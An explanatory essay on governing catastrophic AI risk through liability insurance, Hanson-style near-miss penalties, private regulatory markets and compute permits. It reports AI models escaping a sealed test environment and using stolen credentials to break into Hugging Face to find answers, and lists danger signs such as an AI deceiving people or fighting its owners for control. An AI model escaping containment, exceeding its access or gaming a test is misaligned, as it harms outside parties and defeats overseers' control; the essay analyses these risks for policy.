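Cyber insurance suggests that insurers can profit from a risk for years without making their customers much safer. According to CSIS, a 2025 study by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, imposed shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also arguably helped to finance criminals by routinely reimbursing ransoms.

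CSIS blames the failure on a lack of shared data and reliable ways to check customers' security. Competition among insurers probably contributed, because when one insurer pays to improve a customer's security, a rival can win that customer the next year with a lower premium and benefit from the improvement. A single AI insurer would not have that problem.

Evidence from pollution insurance gives some further support to Trout's focus on catastrophes. The studies he reviews suggest that insurance reduces large accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but does little to reduce small, frequent pollution and may sometimes increase it.

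### How large a loss can insurers carry?

Even a perfect insurer would run out of money covering transformative AI. The table compares some relevant sums with the expected cost of covering them against an event with a 1% chance of happening.

| Sum | What it represents | Expected cost at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | OpenAI's reported cover for new AI risks in 2025 | $3 million |
| $20 billion | Trout's estimate of the most that one company can insure commercially | $200 million |
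| $50 billion | The policy in the example above | $500 million |
| $1.1 trillion | Capital of all American property and casualty insurers | $11 billion |
| $50 trillion | A global catastrophe | $500 billion |

The catastrophe would cost about 45 times the capital of all American property and casualty insurers combined, and they also need that capital to cover hurricanes, fires and car crashes. The expected cost alone would be more than half of the roughly $900 billion they collect in premiums each year.

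Even the $50 billion policy would be hard to provide. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A catastrophe with a 1% chance is more likely than that, so a specialist insurer under such rules would need nearly the whole $50 billion in reserve. If its investors wanted an extra 8% a year for risking their money, that would come to $4 billion, and the premium would have to be about $4.5 billion, or 9% of the cover. This is within the 6% to 10% range that insurers told Trout they would charge for much smaller AI policies.

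Most of that premium pays for the capital the insurer must hold. If the developer reduced the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.6%, the insurer's expected cost would fall by only $200 million, less than 5% of the premium. A diversified insurer could hold less capital for each risk and offer a proportionally larger discount, but few insurers want a $50 billion exposure to any single risk.

The policy would also do little to stop the release in the earlier limited-liability example, which risked $50 trillion in harm. A $4.5 billion premium would cut the owners' expected profit from $10 billion to $5.5 billion, so they would still go ahead. The insurer might well agree to cover them, because it would be paid a fair price for the risk and could lose no more than $50 billion. Refusing cover is an insurer's strongest power, but an insurer has reason to refuse only to avoid its own losses, which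 here are a thousandth of the total.

Trout accepts that no commercial insurer can cover human extinction, but argues that lesser disasters may have the same causes. A safeguard that stops a model from copying itself onto other people's computers could prevent both a $5 billion accident, which the insurer would have to pay for, and a far worse one.

### Making near misses expensive

The economist Robin Hanson bases a liability rule on this connection in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario where an AI improves itself very fast, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson worries about it less than many people do, so he wants a policy that would cost little if he is right and help a great deal if he is wrong. For every such catastrophe, he expects many similar incidents that fall short, for instance because the AI fails to hide its plans. If developers have to pay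 heavily for those incidents, their efforts to avoid them should also make the catastrophe less likely.

Hanson would make liability strict, as it is for people who use dynamite or keep tigers, and require developers to insure against it. Damages would be

*D = (M + H) × F^N*,

where *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed sum above zero, *F* is a multiplier greater than 1, and *N* is the number of danger signs that contributed to the harm. There are eight signs: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control or stole other people's property, or its owners were negligent in monitoring it.

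If *M* is $10 million, *H* is $100 million, *F* is 2 and *N* is 3, the damages are $110 million × 2³, or $880 million. With none of the signs they would be $110 million, and with all eight they would be about $28 billion. Because of the fixed sum, the developer would still owe about $80 million for a dangerous incident with three signs that happened to do almost no harm.

Such penalties are useful because ordinary damages fail in the worst case. If everyone is dead, nobody can sue. LawAI, a legal think tank, points out that even a lesser catastrophe could bankrupt the developer or leave the courts unable to function. After a near miss, the company is still solvent, the courts still work, and there is evidence of what went wrong. An insurer can also pay the penalty, so the premium can reflect the risk of catastrophe.

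The right size for the penalties depends on how many near misses there are for every catastrophe, which nobody knows. In the limited-liability example, the developer can pay $1 trillion of the $50 trillion, leaving $49 trillion unpaid. If there were 100,000 near misses for every catastrophe, an extra penalty of $490 million for each near miss would make up the difference. If there were only 1,000, each penalty would have to be $49 billion, more than twice what Trout thinks a company can insure.

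The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would base the penalty on the risk itself. In an example from *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, releasing a system creates a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, and the developer owes a millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy. If one counts only the 8 billion people now alive, at $10 million each, the penalty is $80 billion, spread over the related cases that reach court. Weil would penalise an incident heavily only where the cheapest way to prevent it would also reduce the risk of extinction. Extinction risk is a better target than Hanson's list of danger signs, but counting those signs is much easier than estimating a probability on which experts differ enormously, as a court would have to do under Weil's proposal.

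Hanson's count has its own problems, as an incident in July 2026 illustrates. OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers. The models were acting as agents and used stolen credentials, but lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI's monitoring was negligent and whether the models had a wide range of tasks. If the harm were $1 million, with the same *M* and *F* as before, the damages would be $44 million if only the first two signs counted and $176 million if all four did. Many ordinary AI products are also agents with a wide range of tasks, so the damages for a routine accident could be four times as high for reasons that have little to do with escape or deception.

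A more serious objection is that developers would try to hide near misses. CSIS recommends almost the opposite, a confidential database modelled on one used in American aviation. Pilots and air traffic controllers send that database tens of thousands of reports a year, partly because reporting gives them some protection from punishment. The two approaches could coexist if developers paid Hanson's damages only for incidents that harmed outsiders and could report the others without punishment. Developers would then pay nothing for an escape attempt that staff stopped in time, although it may be as good a warning as one that succeeded.

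### Insurers retreat from AI

For now, insurers are moving away from covering AI. Standard wording that lets American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies took effect in January 2026. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover just because the plaintiff mentioned AI.

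CSIS calls it regulation by withdrawal when insurers stop covering AI risks. A business that loses its cover has a reason to use less AI or choose a safer supplier, but no insurer will inspect its systems or tell it how to improve them. The loss of cover puts little pressure on AI developers, because their contracts limit what they owe business customers. OpenAI's standard terms, for example, cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

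Many older policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* found more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such "silent" cover. Silent cover does little for safety, because the insurer may have to pay but has neither charged for the risk nor asked about precautions. Customers cannot rely on it either. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* notes that most cyber policies cover only attacks by humans, so Hugging Face's own policy may not cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

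PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry think these warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. The suspicion is reasonable, because the company behind the report, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells such policies and employs Trout. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey also expect a dedicated market to develop without help, as one did for cyber risk.

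A small market for AI insurance already exists. AIUC, whose launch Fortune (2025) reported, combines insurance with a safety standard for AI agents. Its customers must pass outside tests every quarter and can buy up to $50 million of cover, while Armilla, a competitor, offers up to $25 million. This gives companies an incentive to meet the standard. But the standard mostly concerns failures that customers would notice and punish anyway, where Trout thinks insurers have least to add. Developers' own cover is also limited. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times OpenAI's reported insurance limit, and had to pay it from its own funds.

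### Compulsory cover, catastrophe bonds and a federal backstop

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance like that required of the nuclear industry. The effect on developers' incentives would depend mainly on the amount of coverage. Trout's $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year if the premium were 10% of the limit, and a leading developer could easily afford that. The policy's main benefit would be that the developer had to satisfy an inspector.

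A reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Foom Liability*, suggests requiring the most ambitious laboratories to carry $10 billion to $100 billion of insurance. The upper figure is five times what Trout thinks any company can buy, so the requirement could work as a ban until someone found the capital. The reply's author at first saw Hanson's idea as nearly a total ban on AGI, but later preferred it to a pause. Either amount would do little to restrain developers if they could use captive insurers, which OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered, because a captive only puts the parent company's own money in a separate account, and no outsider judges the risk.

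Catastrophe bonds could bring in capital from beyond the insurance industry. Investors might lend an insurer $1 billion at a high interest rate, agreeing to lose the money if a specified disaster happens before the bond matures. The interest rate would be a public estimate of the danger, and if it rose, the developer would pay a higher premium. Investors would need to understand the risk, however, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that they know far less about it than developers do. Investors also have no inspectors, so unless the insurer inspects the developer, a bond would spread the loss without doing much to prevent it.

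The federal government could cover losses above what private capital can bear. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop like Price-Anderson's. Under figures in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, private cover would pay roughly the first $500 million, the AI industry would collectively pay the next tens of billions, and the government would pay only after that. The industry layer would give developers a reason to police one another, especially if they paid into it beforehand. If the government layer were free, it would weaken the incentive to be careful. The federal terrorism programme charges insurers nothing in advance, and Trout cites evidence that it has made them less careful than insurers in other countries.

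Refusing to promise a backstop would not solve this, because a government will help the victims of a huge disaster whatever it has said beforehand. Trout proposes instead that the government charge developers a premium for the losses that private insurers cannot cover. The government would not need $50 trillion in reserve, because the premium, like a Pigouvian tax, would mainly serve to discourage developers from taking dangerous risks.

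Unlike a private insurer, the government could charge for all of the harm. For the hypothetical release, a 1% risk would mean a premium of $500 billion, and no developer would pay that to gain $20 billion. If the risk were 0.01%, the premium would be $5 billion and the release would go ahead. The decision would depend entirely on an official estimate of the risk, and officials would have no past claims to base it on. The National Flood Insurance Program has had trouble setting accurate premiums even for floods.

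## Can private regulators compete for clients without lowering standards?

Officials who lack the skill to judge an AI system could license private specialists to do it and require developers to hire one. Competition for developers' business would give the specialists a reason to invent faster and cheaper tests, but also a reason to go easy on their clients.

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this arrangement a regulatory market. Anthropic would itself have to hire a regulator under their proposal, which they first made in 2019. A revised version of their article appeared in a law journal in 2026. They argue that governments have a "technical deficit", because legislators and officials cannot turn a demand for safe AI into precise tests or revise those tests as fast as the technology changes. Governments have therefore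 left the details to industry bodies, which creates the "democratic deficit" mentioned earlier because those details include value judgements.

International standards have both problems. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, has to adopt objectives such as fairness, but it decides for itself what fairness requires and how to measure it. Most of the experts who write such standards work for companies that will use them, and the public has to pay to read them. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on fourteen standards.

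### Outcomes, licences and fees

In a regulatory market, the government would decide what regulation should achieve. It might set a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. Private regulators, which could be companies or non-profits, would apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve these outcomes. Developers would have to hire a licensed regulator, pay its fees and obey its rules, and the regulator could fine them if they did not. A dissatisfied developer could switch to another regulator.

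Hadfield and Clark want regulators to compete on price and efficiency but not on how much safety they demand, since all of them would have to achieve the same outcomes. The government could check this by comparing the accident rates of different regulators' clients. If a regulator's clients did badly, the government could attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it.

A regulator could also hold licences in several countries. A developer might then enter all those markets with one set of tests, even if the governments had never agreed on a common standard.

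Accident counts don't help with a catastrophe that has never happened, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. To guard against that danger, Hadfield and Clark suggest licensing companies that specialise in red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The government would set a date by which developers of the most advanced models had to hire one of these companies. An official group of experts would license companies whose tests gave high confidence that a model would not help terrorists, and would re-examine those companies often.

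This is a sensible way to begin, but the experts could not observe the outcome, so they would be judging the quality of the tests. They would need to know enough about biology and AI to recognise a bad test, and one reason for using private regulators was that government had too few such people.

### From compulsory regulators to voluntary certificates

American states have mostly considered a milder version, in which private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs) certify AI systems. Fathom, a non-profit, promotes the idea and has written model legislation. Certification is usually voluntary, and the main incentive for developers is some protection if they are sued.

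| Place | Progress by late 2026 | Would developers have to take part? | Effect of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Legislature passed a pilot for October 2027 to March 2031 | No | Developer can use it as evidence in private lawsuits |
| Virginia | Enacted a study of IVOs | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Ohio | Bill went to committee in February | No | Courts presume the developer is not liable |
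| California | Bill failed | No | Shield from liability |
| US Congress | House bill introduced in July | Yes, the largest | IVOs report to federal overseers |

The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, is closest to the original proposal because it would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists Virginia's study among the laws enacted this year. A bill in the Minnesota Legislature would also license IVOs. A handout on the Minnesota House's website, *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, describes certification as a "gold standard" seal of approval.

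The protection from lawsuits varies a good deal. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, a victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of misconduct that caused the injury. The listed misconduct includes recklessness, deceiving the IVO and ignoring its instructions, but not ordinary carelessness. A careless developer that was honest with its IVO and followed its instructions would probably keep its protection.

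Connecticut's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) was more cautious. It let developers use a certificate as evidence when private parties sued them for injury or property damage, but not when the state took action against them. *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) has since replaced the pilot with one that the legislature's analysts describe as substantially similar. The state may approve at most five IVOs.

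In Ohio and Connecticut, each IVO would propose its own definition of acceptable risk, along with the measurements and targets, and officials would decide whether to approve them. Approval gives the public some control, but a private organisation would still draft the value judgements that Hadfield and Clark want the government to make.

Ohio's IVOs could also change their standards as soon as they notified the attorney general, who would have six months to object. An IVO could therefore respond quickly to a new danger, but it could also weaken its tests and certify several models before anyone stopped it.

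In either state, a developer that lost its certificate for a dangerous model would lose some legal protection but could keep selling it. In a compulsory regulatory market, a developer that no regulator would accept could not lawfully operate.

### Is there a market yet?

In April 2024, 33 experts met at a University of Toronto workshop to work out how regulatory markets could operate. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, they found that governments needed clearer goals and more technical expertise, that the market needed licensing systems, insurance and guidance, and that pilot projects would have to test the idea in practice. Connecticut's pilot will be one such test, though it will begin more than three years after the workshop.

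Fathom held its own workshop in Paris in February 2026. Its report, *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, describes a consensus in favour of competing independent verifiers, which is unsurprising given that Fathom organised the event and Hadfield opened it. The less favourable findings are more informative. Panellists said that industry did not yet want enough independent testing to support a large market, and that venture capitalists were reluctant to invest in one. They also said that typical tests use a handful of prompts, while some failures emerge only after hundreds of exchanges with a model.

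Weak demand is a serious problem for a voluntary scheme. The Ohio General Assembly's fiscal analysts expect the bill to affect very few lawsuits in the near term, so a certificate might not be worth much to a developer. Legislators could attract more developers by offering stronger protection from lawsuits, but developers would then have less reason to prevent harms the certificate doesn't cover. Compulsory verification would create demand without this trade-off.

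### Choosing one's own examiner

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that competition will make independent verification organisations (IVOs) lenient. An IVO needs repeat business from the developers it examines, and a developer that expects to fail one IVO's tests can go to another. Officials could revoke the licences of lenient IVOs, but to spot leniency they would need the expertise to check the IVOs' technical judgements. Weil adds that a government with that expertise would have much less reason to outsource the work.

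Developers could benefit from shopping around even if every IVO were honest. Suppose each of five IVOs has a 10% chance of passing an unsafe model by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A developer that could try all five and publish only the favourable result would be about four times as likely to get a certificate as one that had to accept the first result. Officials could prevent this by making IVOs report every failed test, or by assigning each developer to an IVO at random.

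The conflict of interest created by payment is harder to fix. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may approve them without real scrutiny, and suggests that insurers or regulators might pay instead. It does not recommend a particular arrangement because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. If a levy on developers paid for the tests and officials chose which IVOs ran them, IVOs could still compete, but they would have to please the government. Developers would lose the power to reject an expensive or incompetent IVO, which Hadfield and Clark regard as a benefit of a market.

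Supporters of private regulation recognised the conflict of interest before Weil wrote. Hadfield and Clark would rely on the threat of revoking a regulator's licence, and expect regulators to expose competitors that cheat. They also think a government could supervise five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand AI companies. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, suggests making regulators' employees sell their shares in AI companies, limiting the proportion who come from the industry, and keeping recent industry employees off the board. These rules would prevent some obvious abuses, but an IVO would still need developers' fees to pay its staff.

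Weil proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance and letting the insurers examine them. An insurer that passed a dangerous developer would have to pay for the resulting harm, so it would have more reason than an IVO to judge accurately. He thinks Congress could do this by amending the FRONTIER Act. The government would set the amount of coverage and make sure that insurers could pay, without having to judge which models were safe.

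Before Weil's article appeared, Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, argued in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that insurers cannot price AI risk until the government has set clear liability rules. This is a reason to write the rules, but it hardly counts against Weil, who also wants the government to act first. A better reply to Weil is that IVOs could have something to lose too. Under Ohio's bill, the attorney general would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified caused a material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent, although the IVO may get a chance to correct the problem first.

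That rule is crude because it ignores how careful an IVO has been. If an IVO had verified 200 AI applications, each with a 1% chance of causing such a harm in a given year, it would have an 87% chance of facing revocation within the year. Connecticut's first version was fairer because an IVO could lose its approval over an accident only if the accident revealed a material deficiency in its methods, though officials would then have to judge those methods.

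Weil is right that insurance gives examiners a better incentive, at least for harms insurers can afford. For extreme catastrophes, he accepts that an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor, and he wants targeted public oversight of those risks. The officials providing this oversight would need the technical judgement he hoped insurance would make unnecessary.

### Credit ratings and electrical goods

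Credit-rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the institutions that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. An agency that gave low ratings could lose business to a more lenient competitor. Many of the ratings turned out to be far too high.

Weil blames the agencies' failure on their dependence on clients, while Hadfield and Clark emphasise that the law shielded the agencies from liability for mistakes and that no part of government formally supervised them. Since the agencies had both problems, we cannot tell from their failure whether good supervision would have overcome the conflict of interest.

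Poor government supervision clearly does not keep private regulators from lowering standards. The American aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify Boeing's own aircraft, and government inspectors repeatedly reported that the regulator's oversight was inadequate before two 737 MAX airliners crashed. Hadfield and Clark cite this case to warn that a regulatory market would fail if governments did not pay for proper supervision.

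Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods, has a much better record even though manufacturers pay for its tests. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they lost money when faulty wiring burned down buildings. Weil credits them with establishing its reputation for honesty. Manufacturers later began paying for the tests, and he thinks the laboratory has stayed honest because people who buy electrical goods are usually the ones a fault would hurt. They therefore prefer products that have passed serious tests. People who are harmed by AI but aren't customers have no such influence over its developer.

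This explanation is incomplete, because inaccurate credit ratings also hurt the people who bought the rated securities. Investors may have been easier to fool than appliance buyers because mortgage securities looked safe for years and then failed together, whereas faulty appliances fail one at a time. Catastrophic AI risks are similar to mortgage securities in this respect, so customers could learn little about the quality of an IVO's tests from years without an accident.

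Many investors also had reason to welcome generous ratings, because financial rules favoured highly rated securities. Ohio's bill could have a similar effect. Its presumption would protect businesses that used a verified model as well as the developer, so those businesses might want the model certified for the legal protection even if they doubted the tests. Connecticut's version carries less of this risk, since a court could give a worthless certificate no weight.

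### A model of competing regulators

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, used game theory to study how a government should reward private regulators. In their model, a regulator can invest in good tests, which detect unsafe companies 60% of the time in the main example, or save money and detect none. Each company knows which choice its regulator made before deciding how to behave. It can act safely in every case, in no case, or only when its regulator has invested in good tests. Unsafe companies develop AI faster but risk a disaster.

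The researchers compared two kinds of payment. A "bounty" rewards a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from any that missed an unsafe company. The table shows a regulator's profit when good tests cost 1 unit more than useless ones and the government's payment is 1.2 units.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, good tests | Bounty, useless tests | Vigilant payment, good tests | Vigilant payment, useless tests |
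|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties for catching unsafe companies fail because companies behave when a good regulator is watching, so the regulator catches nobody and has no income to cover its costs, however large the bounty. Bova and colleagues simulated populations of companies and regulators that copied their more successful peers. Regulators stopped investing in good tests, and companies acted unsafely in many cases where society would have preferred caution.

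Vigilant payments did much better, because a regulator could earn money by deterring unsafe behaviour. Many regulators invested in good tests, but some did not, partly because once every company is safe, a regulator with useless tests earns 1.2 and one with good tests earns only 0.2 (first row of the table). Regulators therefore become complacent, and unsafe companies can return.

The model leaves out much of Weil's objection. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators that they think will judge them favourably, but they do not explicitly model regulators colluding with their clients. They also assume that the government always discovers when a regulator has missed an unsafe company. A small extension shows how much depends on this assumption. Let *c* be the amount a regulator gives up by being strict, including any fees it loses to lenient competitors, and let *m* be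 the chance that the government discovers a missed company. If companies cheat whenever their regulator is lenient, strictness pays only when the government's payment *g* satisfies

*g > c/m*.

Suppose strictness costs a regulator $10 million a year for each client. The government's payment has to exceed $10 million if it discovers every failure, $20 million if it discovers half, and $100 million if it discovers one in ten. If strictness also loses the regulator $10 million in fees, all three figures double. The government could instead threaten to revoke a valuable licence, but how valuable the licence had to be would depend on the share of failures discovered in the same way.

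Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government that did the testing itself and was equally good at it. Direct regulation deterred all the unsafe behaviour that society wanted to prevent. But it also slowed companies down when the risk was worth taking, whereas private regulators tended to stop investing in such cases. The researchers concluded that a regulatory market was better when nobody knew how dangerous the technology was.

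Their own results weaken that conclusion for transformative AI. When they added large harms to outsiders to the model, excessive regulation was no longer an important concern. The market's main advantage in the model would then matter little, and direct regulation would prevent more of the dangerous behaviour. Hadfield and Clark would reply that a government could not match private regulators' tests, because it cannot recruit enough engineers or innovate as quickly. The choice therefore depends heavily on how good a government could become at testing AI.

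### How much would the government have to know?

A government with limited expertise can supervise private regulators if they have many clients. Suppose an IVO has wrongly passed 20 of its 200 clients, and officials retest a random 5% of the 200 with tests that detect four out of five unsafe systems. Each of the 20 has a 4% chance of being caught, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. If the IVO could lose its licence over one failure, that might be enough to keep it honest. This is a good argument for regulatory markets in fields where thousands of companies use AI, such as hiring software and banking.

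Transformative AI is likely to come from a handful of developers, so an IVO might have only one unsafe client. Officials would then have to retest 70% of the models to have the same 56% chance of catching it. Supervising five IVOs would be little easier than supervising five developers directly. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition might also fail in such a small market, because each regulator needs several clients and will keep improving its tests only if it could lose market share.

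Private examiners could still carry out many of the checks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports a proposal by Merlin Stein and colleagues to use them for frequent, low-risk tests that require no more access than an ordinary user has. Public bodies would be directly involved in tests of dangerous abilities that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could also review a company's security and management under public supervision. The government would then have fewer tests to run, though these would be the hardest ones.

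Officials would need the same access as a good private examiner. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) notes that an auditor who can inspect a model's internal activity should do better than one who sees only its answers, but that companies are reluctant to allow it. More data and computing power may make useful audits possible even when a company refuses. A government would therefore need to pay for enough computing power to run extensive tests, or have the legal authority to demand access.

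Expertise also helps little if officials cannot act on what they find. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) observes that auditors and the companies they examine can share an interest in only looking rigorous, and argues that audits work only when auditors are independent, have access, can publish their findings and are backed by enforcement. A government that discovered a lenient IVO would have to revoke its licence, even if this delayed a leading company's next model while a foreign competitor caught up. Hadfield and Clark concede that their proposal cannot create the political will to do that.

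## Can tradable permits limit dangerous AI development?

Officials can measure the computing power used to train a model even when they cannot judge whether the model is safe. A cap-and-trade system would limit the total computing power available for training advanced AI, divide that total into permits, and let developers buy and sell them. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposed such a system in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum.

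Under Christoph's plan, a regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, mainly by their size, and cap the computing power available for them in a given period. Developers would need permits for each run, but those with strong safeguards would need fewer per unit of computing power. Independent evaluations would help set this rate, called the "risk multiplier". Inspectors would audit runs at random, and penalties would escalate. Permit auctions would raise money for auditors and evaluation facilities in countries that lack them.

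Suppose a permit costs $10 million and a training run uses 40 units of computing power. Without an independent evaluation, the run has a weight of 1.5, so the developer needs 60 permits and pays $600 million. An evaluation lowers the weight to 1.0 and the permit cost to $400 million. The developer therefore saves money by getting the evaluation if it costs less than $200 million.

The same $200 million gives the developer a reason to look for a lenient evaluator, which is the conflict of interest that critics see in private regulators. Lower weights also allow more computing power under the same cap. If the government issued 900 permits, developers could use 600 units of computing power at a weight of 1.5, but 900 units at a weight of 1.0. This would be safe only if evaluation made each unit at least a third less dangerous. Before the training run, evaluators could examine only the developer's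 plans, safeguards and earlier models, because the new model would not exist yet.

### A fixed price or a fixed quantity

A government could instead tax each unit of computing power without limiting the total. If officials knew exactly what computing power was worth to developers, they could set the tax to produce any total they wanted, and the two policies would be equivalent. Martin Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, analysed the choice for a government without this knowledge. A tax fixes the price and leaves the quantity uncertain, while a cap does the reverse.

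Suppose that officials expect developers to use 900 units at a price of $10 million each, and that each $1 million increase in the price reduces use by 20 units. Actual demand at $10 million might be 300 units lower or higher than expected.

| Demand for computing power | Use under a $10 million tax | Use under a cap of 900 units | Permit price under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 units | 800 units | $0 |
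| As expected | 900 units | 900 units | $10 million |
| High | 1,200 units | 900 units | $25 million |

If disaster became likely once developers used more than 1,000 units, the cap would keep them within that limit when demand was high, but the tax would not. If every unit did $10 million of harm, however, the tax would be right in all three cases, because developers would use a unit only when it was worth more than the harm. When demand is low, permits are worthless, so a favourable risk weight saves the developer nothing.

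Weitzman expressed the advantage of a price over a quantity as

*Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²*.

Here *σ²* measures officials' uncertainty about the cost of restraint, *C″* is how fast the cost of each further step rises, and *B″* is how fast the benefit of each further step changes. It is negative because each step usually helps less than the one before. Near a threshold for disaster, the benefit of each further step falls very sharply, so *B″* is a large negative number, *Δ* is negative and a cap is better. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights might attract too few, which would be a disaster.

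Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell object that this argument assumes a single tax rate. A government could instead charge $10 million for each of the first 1,000 units and a prohibitive amount for any more. Kaplow and Shavell find a tax better than a quantity limit if the tax varies with the harm in this way, or if officials can adjust it as they learn.

A cap or a tax is much harder to set if nobody knows where the threshold for catastrophe is. Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, points out that this uncertainty makes the expected harm rise gradually, which weakens the case for a cap. Pizer also simulated a climate with a known threshold, where warming did little damage below three degrees and ruined the economy above four. Even in this simulation, the best cap was never more than 10% better than the best tax. One reason was that a cap on emissions does not directly control temperature,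 so it has to be stricter than necessary in most cases to be safe in the worst ones. A cap on computing power has the same weakness, because it does not directly control what a model can do.

For AI, uncertainty about where the threshold lies may matter less than the size of the harm. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 500 and 1,500 units, and crossing it would do $50 trillion of harm. Each unit in that range adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, or $50 billion of expected harm. Nobody in the illustration would pay that much for a unit, so a correct tax and a correct cap would both stop developers at 500 units. A price of $10 million would be right only if the harm were $10 billion. Making the tax or cap strict enough is therefore more important than choosing between them, and deciding how strict it should be requires an estimate of the danger, which neither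 policy provides.

A tax also has practical drawbacks. Mowshowitz argues in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* that the price of computing power is falling so fast that a tax would gain little time at best, unless it made up most of the cost of each additional use. He adds that a tax would not help against a sudden jump in capability.

### One run can carry most of the danger

A tonne of carbon dioxide does much the same harm wherever a factory emits it, so a regulator does not need to care which factory holds the permit. But the risk from a unit of computing power depends partly on how many other units are used in the same training run. Under a cap of 900 units, 30 companies might each train a model with 30 units, or one company might buy 600 permits for a single run. Both outcomes stay within the cap, but the 600-unit run is much more likely to produce a system with abilities nobody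 has seen before.

Trading may even send permits to the most dangerous project. Christoph expects the market to direct scarce computing power to its most valuable uses. But Felipe Calero (2026) observes in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that the companies willing to pay most may also pose the most risk, for instance if they want to use AI to speed up AI research.

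A $600 million bill would hardly deter the hypothetical developer that could gain $20 billion from a release with a 1% chance of catastrophe. At $10 million a permit, its 40-unit run would need a risk weight of 50 to cancel the gain. Officials could justify that weight only if they could tell this run from a harmless one of the same size, and permits were based on computing power to avoid that judgement. LawAI makes a similar objection to taxing AI risk. Measuring how much one laboratory's actions add to the risk is much harder than measuring a factory's emissions, so LawAI prefers liability.

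*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", though an easy one to measure. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, would use compute as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Christoph partly agrees, since he wants permits to be used alongside other measures such as evaluations and incident reporting.

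A limit on each training run would address the danger of an enormous run more directly. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a hard cap on the computation used for any one neural network and a limit on the rate of computation. Calero would combine a cap on the computing power each company uses for research and development, a progressive tax just below that cap, and a ceiling for individual training runs. The cap and the ceiling are for dangers that might appear suddenly, and the tax is for harms that grow more smoothly. Developers could earn a higher cap by showing that they could manage the risks of faster progress.

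Calero found cap-and-trade less attractive for AI than for carbon, mostly because units of computing power are not interchangeable. He caps research as a whole because final training runs use only about a tenth of a company's research computing, according to the one estimate he cites. If only training were capped, companies could use the rest to invent better methods. But a research cap is harder to enforce, since a company could label experiments as customer service or split itself into several companies. It would also hold back the leaders while their competitors caught up, and in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, developers take fewer precautions when the lead is smaller.

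### More from every unit

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. If the amount needed halves every year, a model that takes 40 units today will take 20 next year and 10 the year after. To hold developers at the same level of capability, the regulator would have to halve the cap every year. If only training runs above 10 units required permits, developers could train the model without any after two years.

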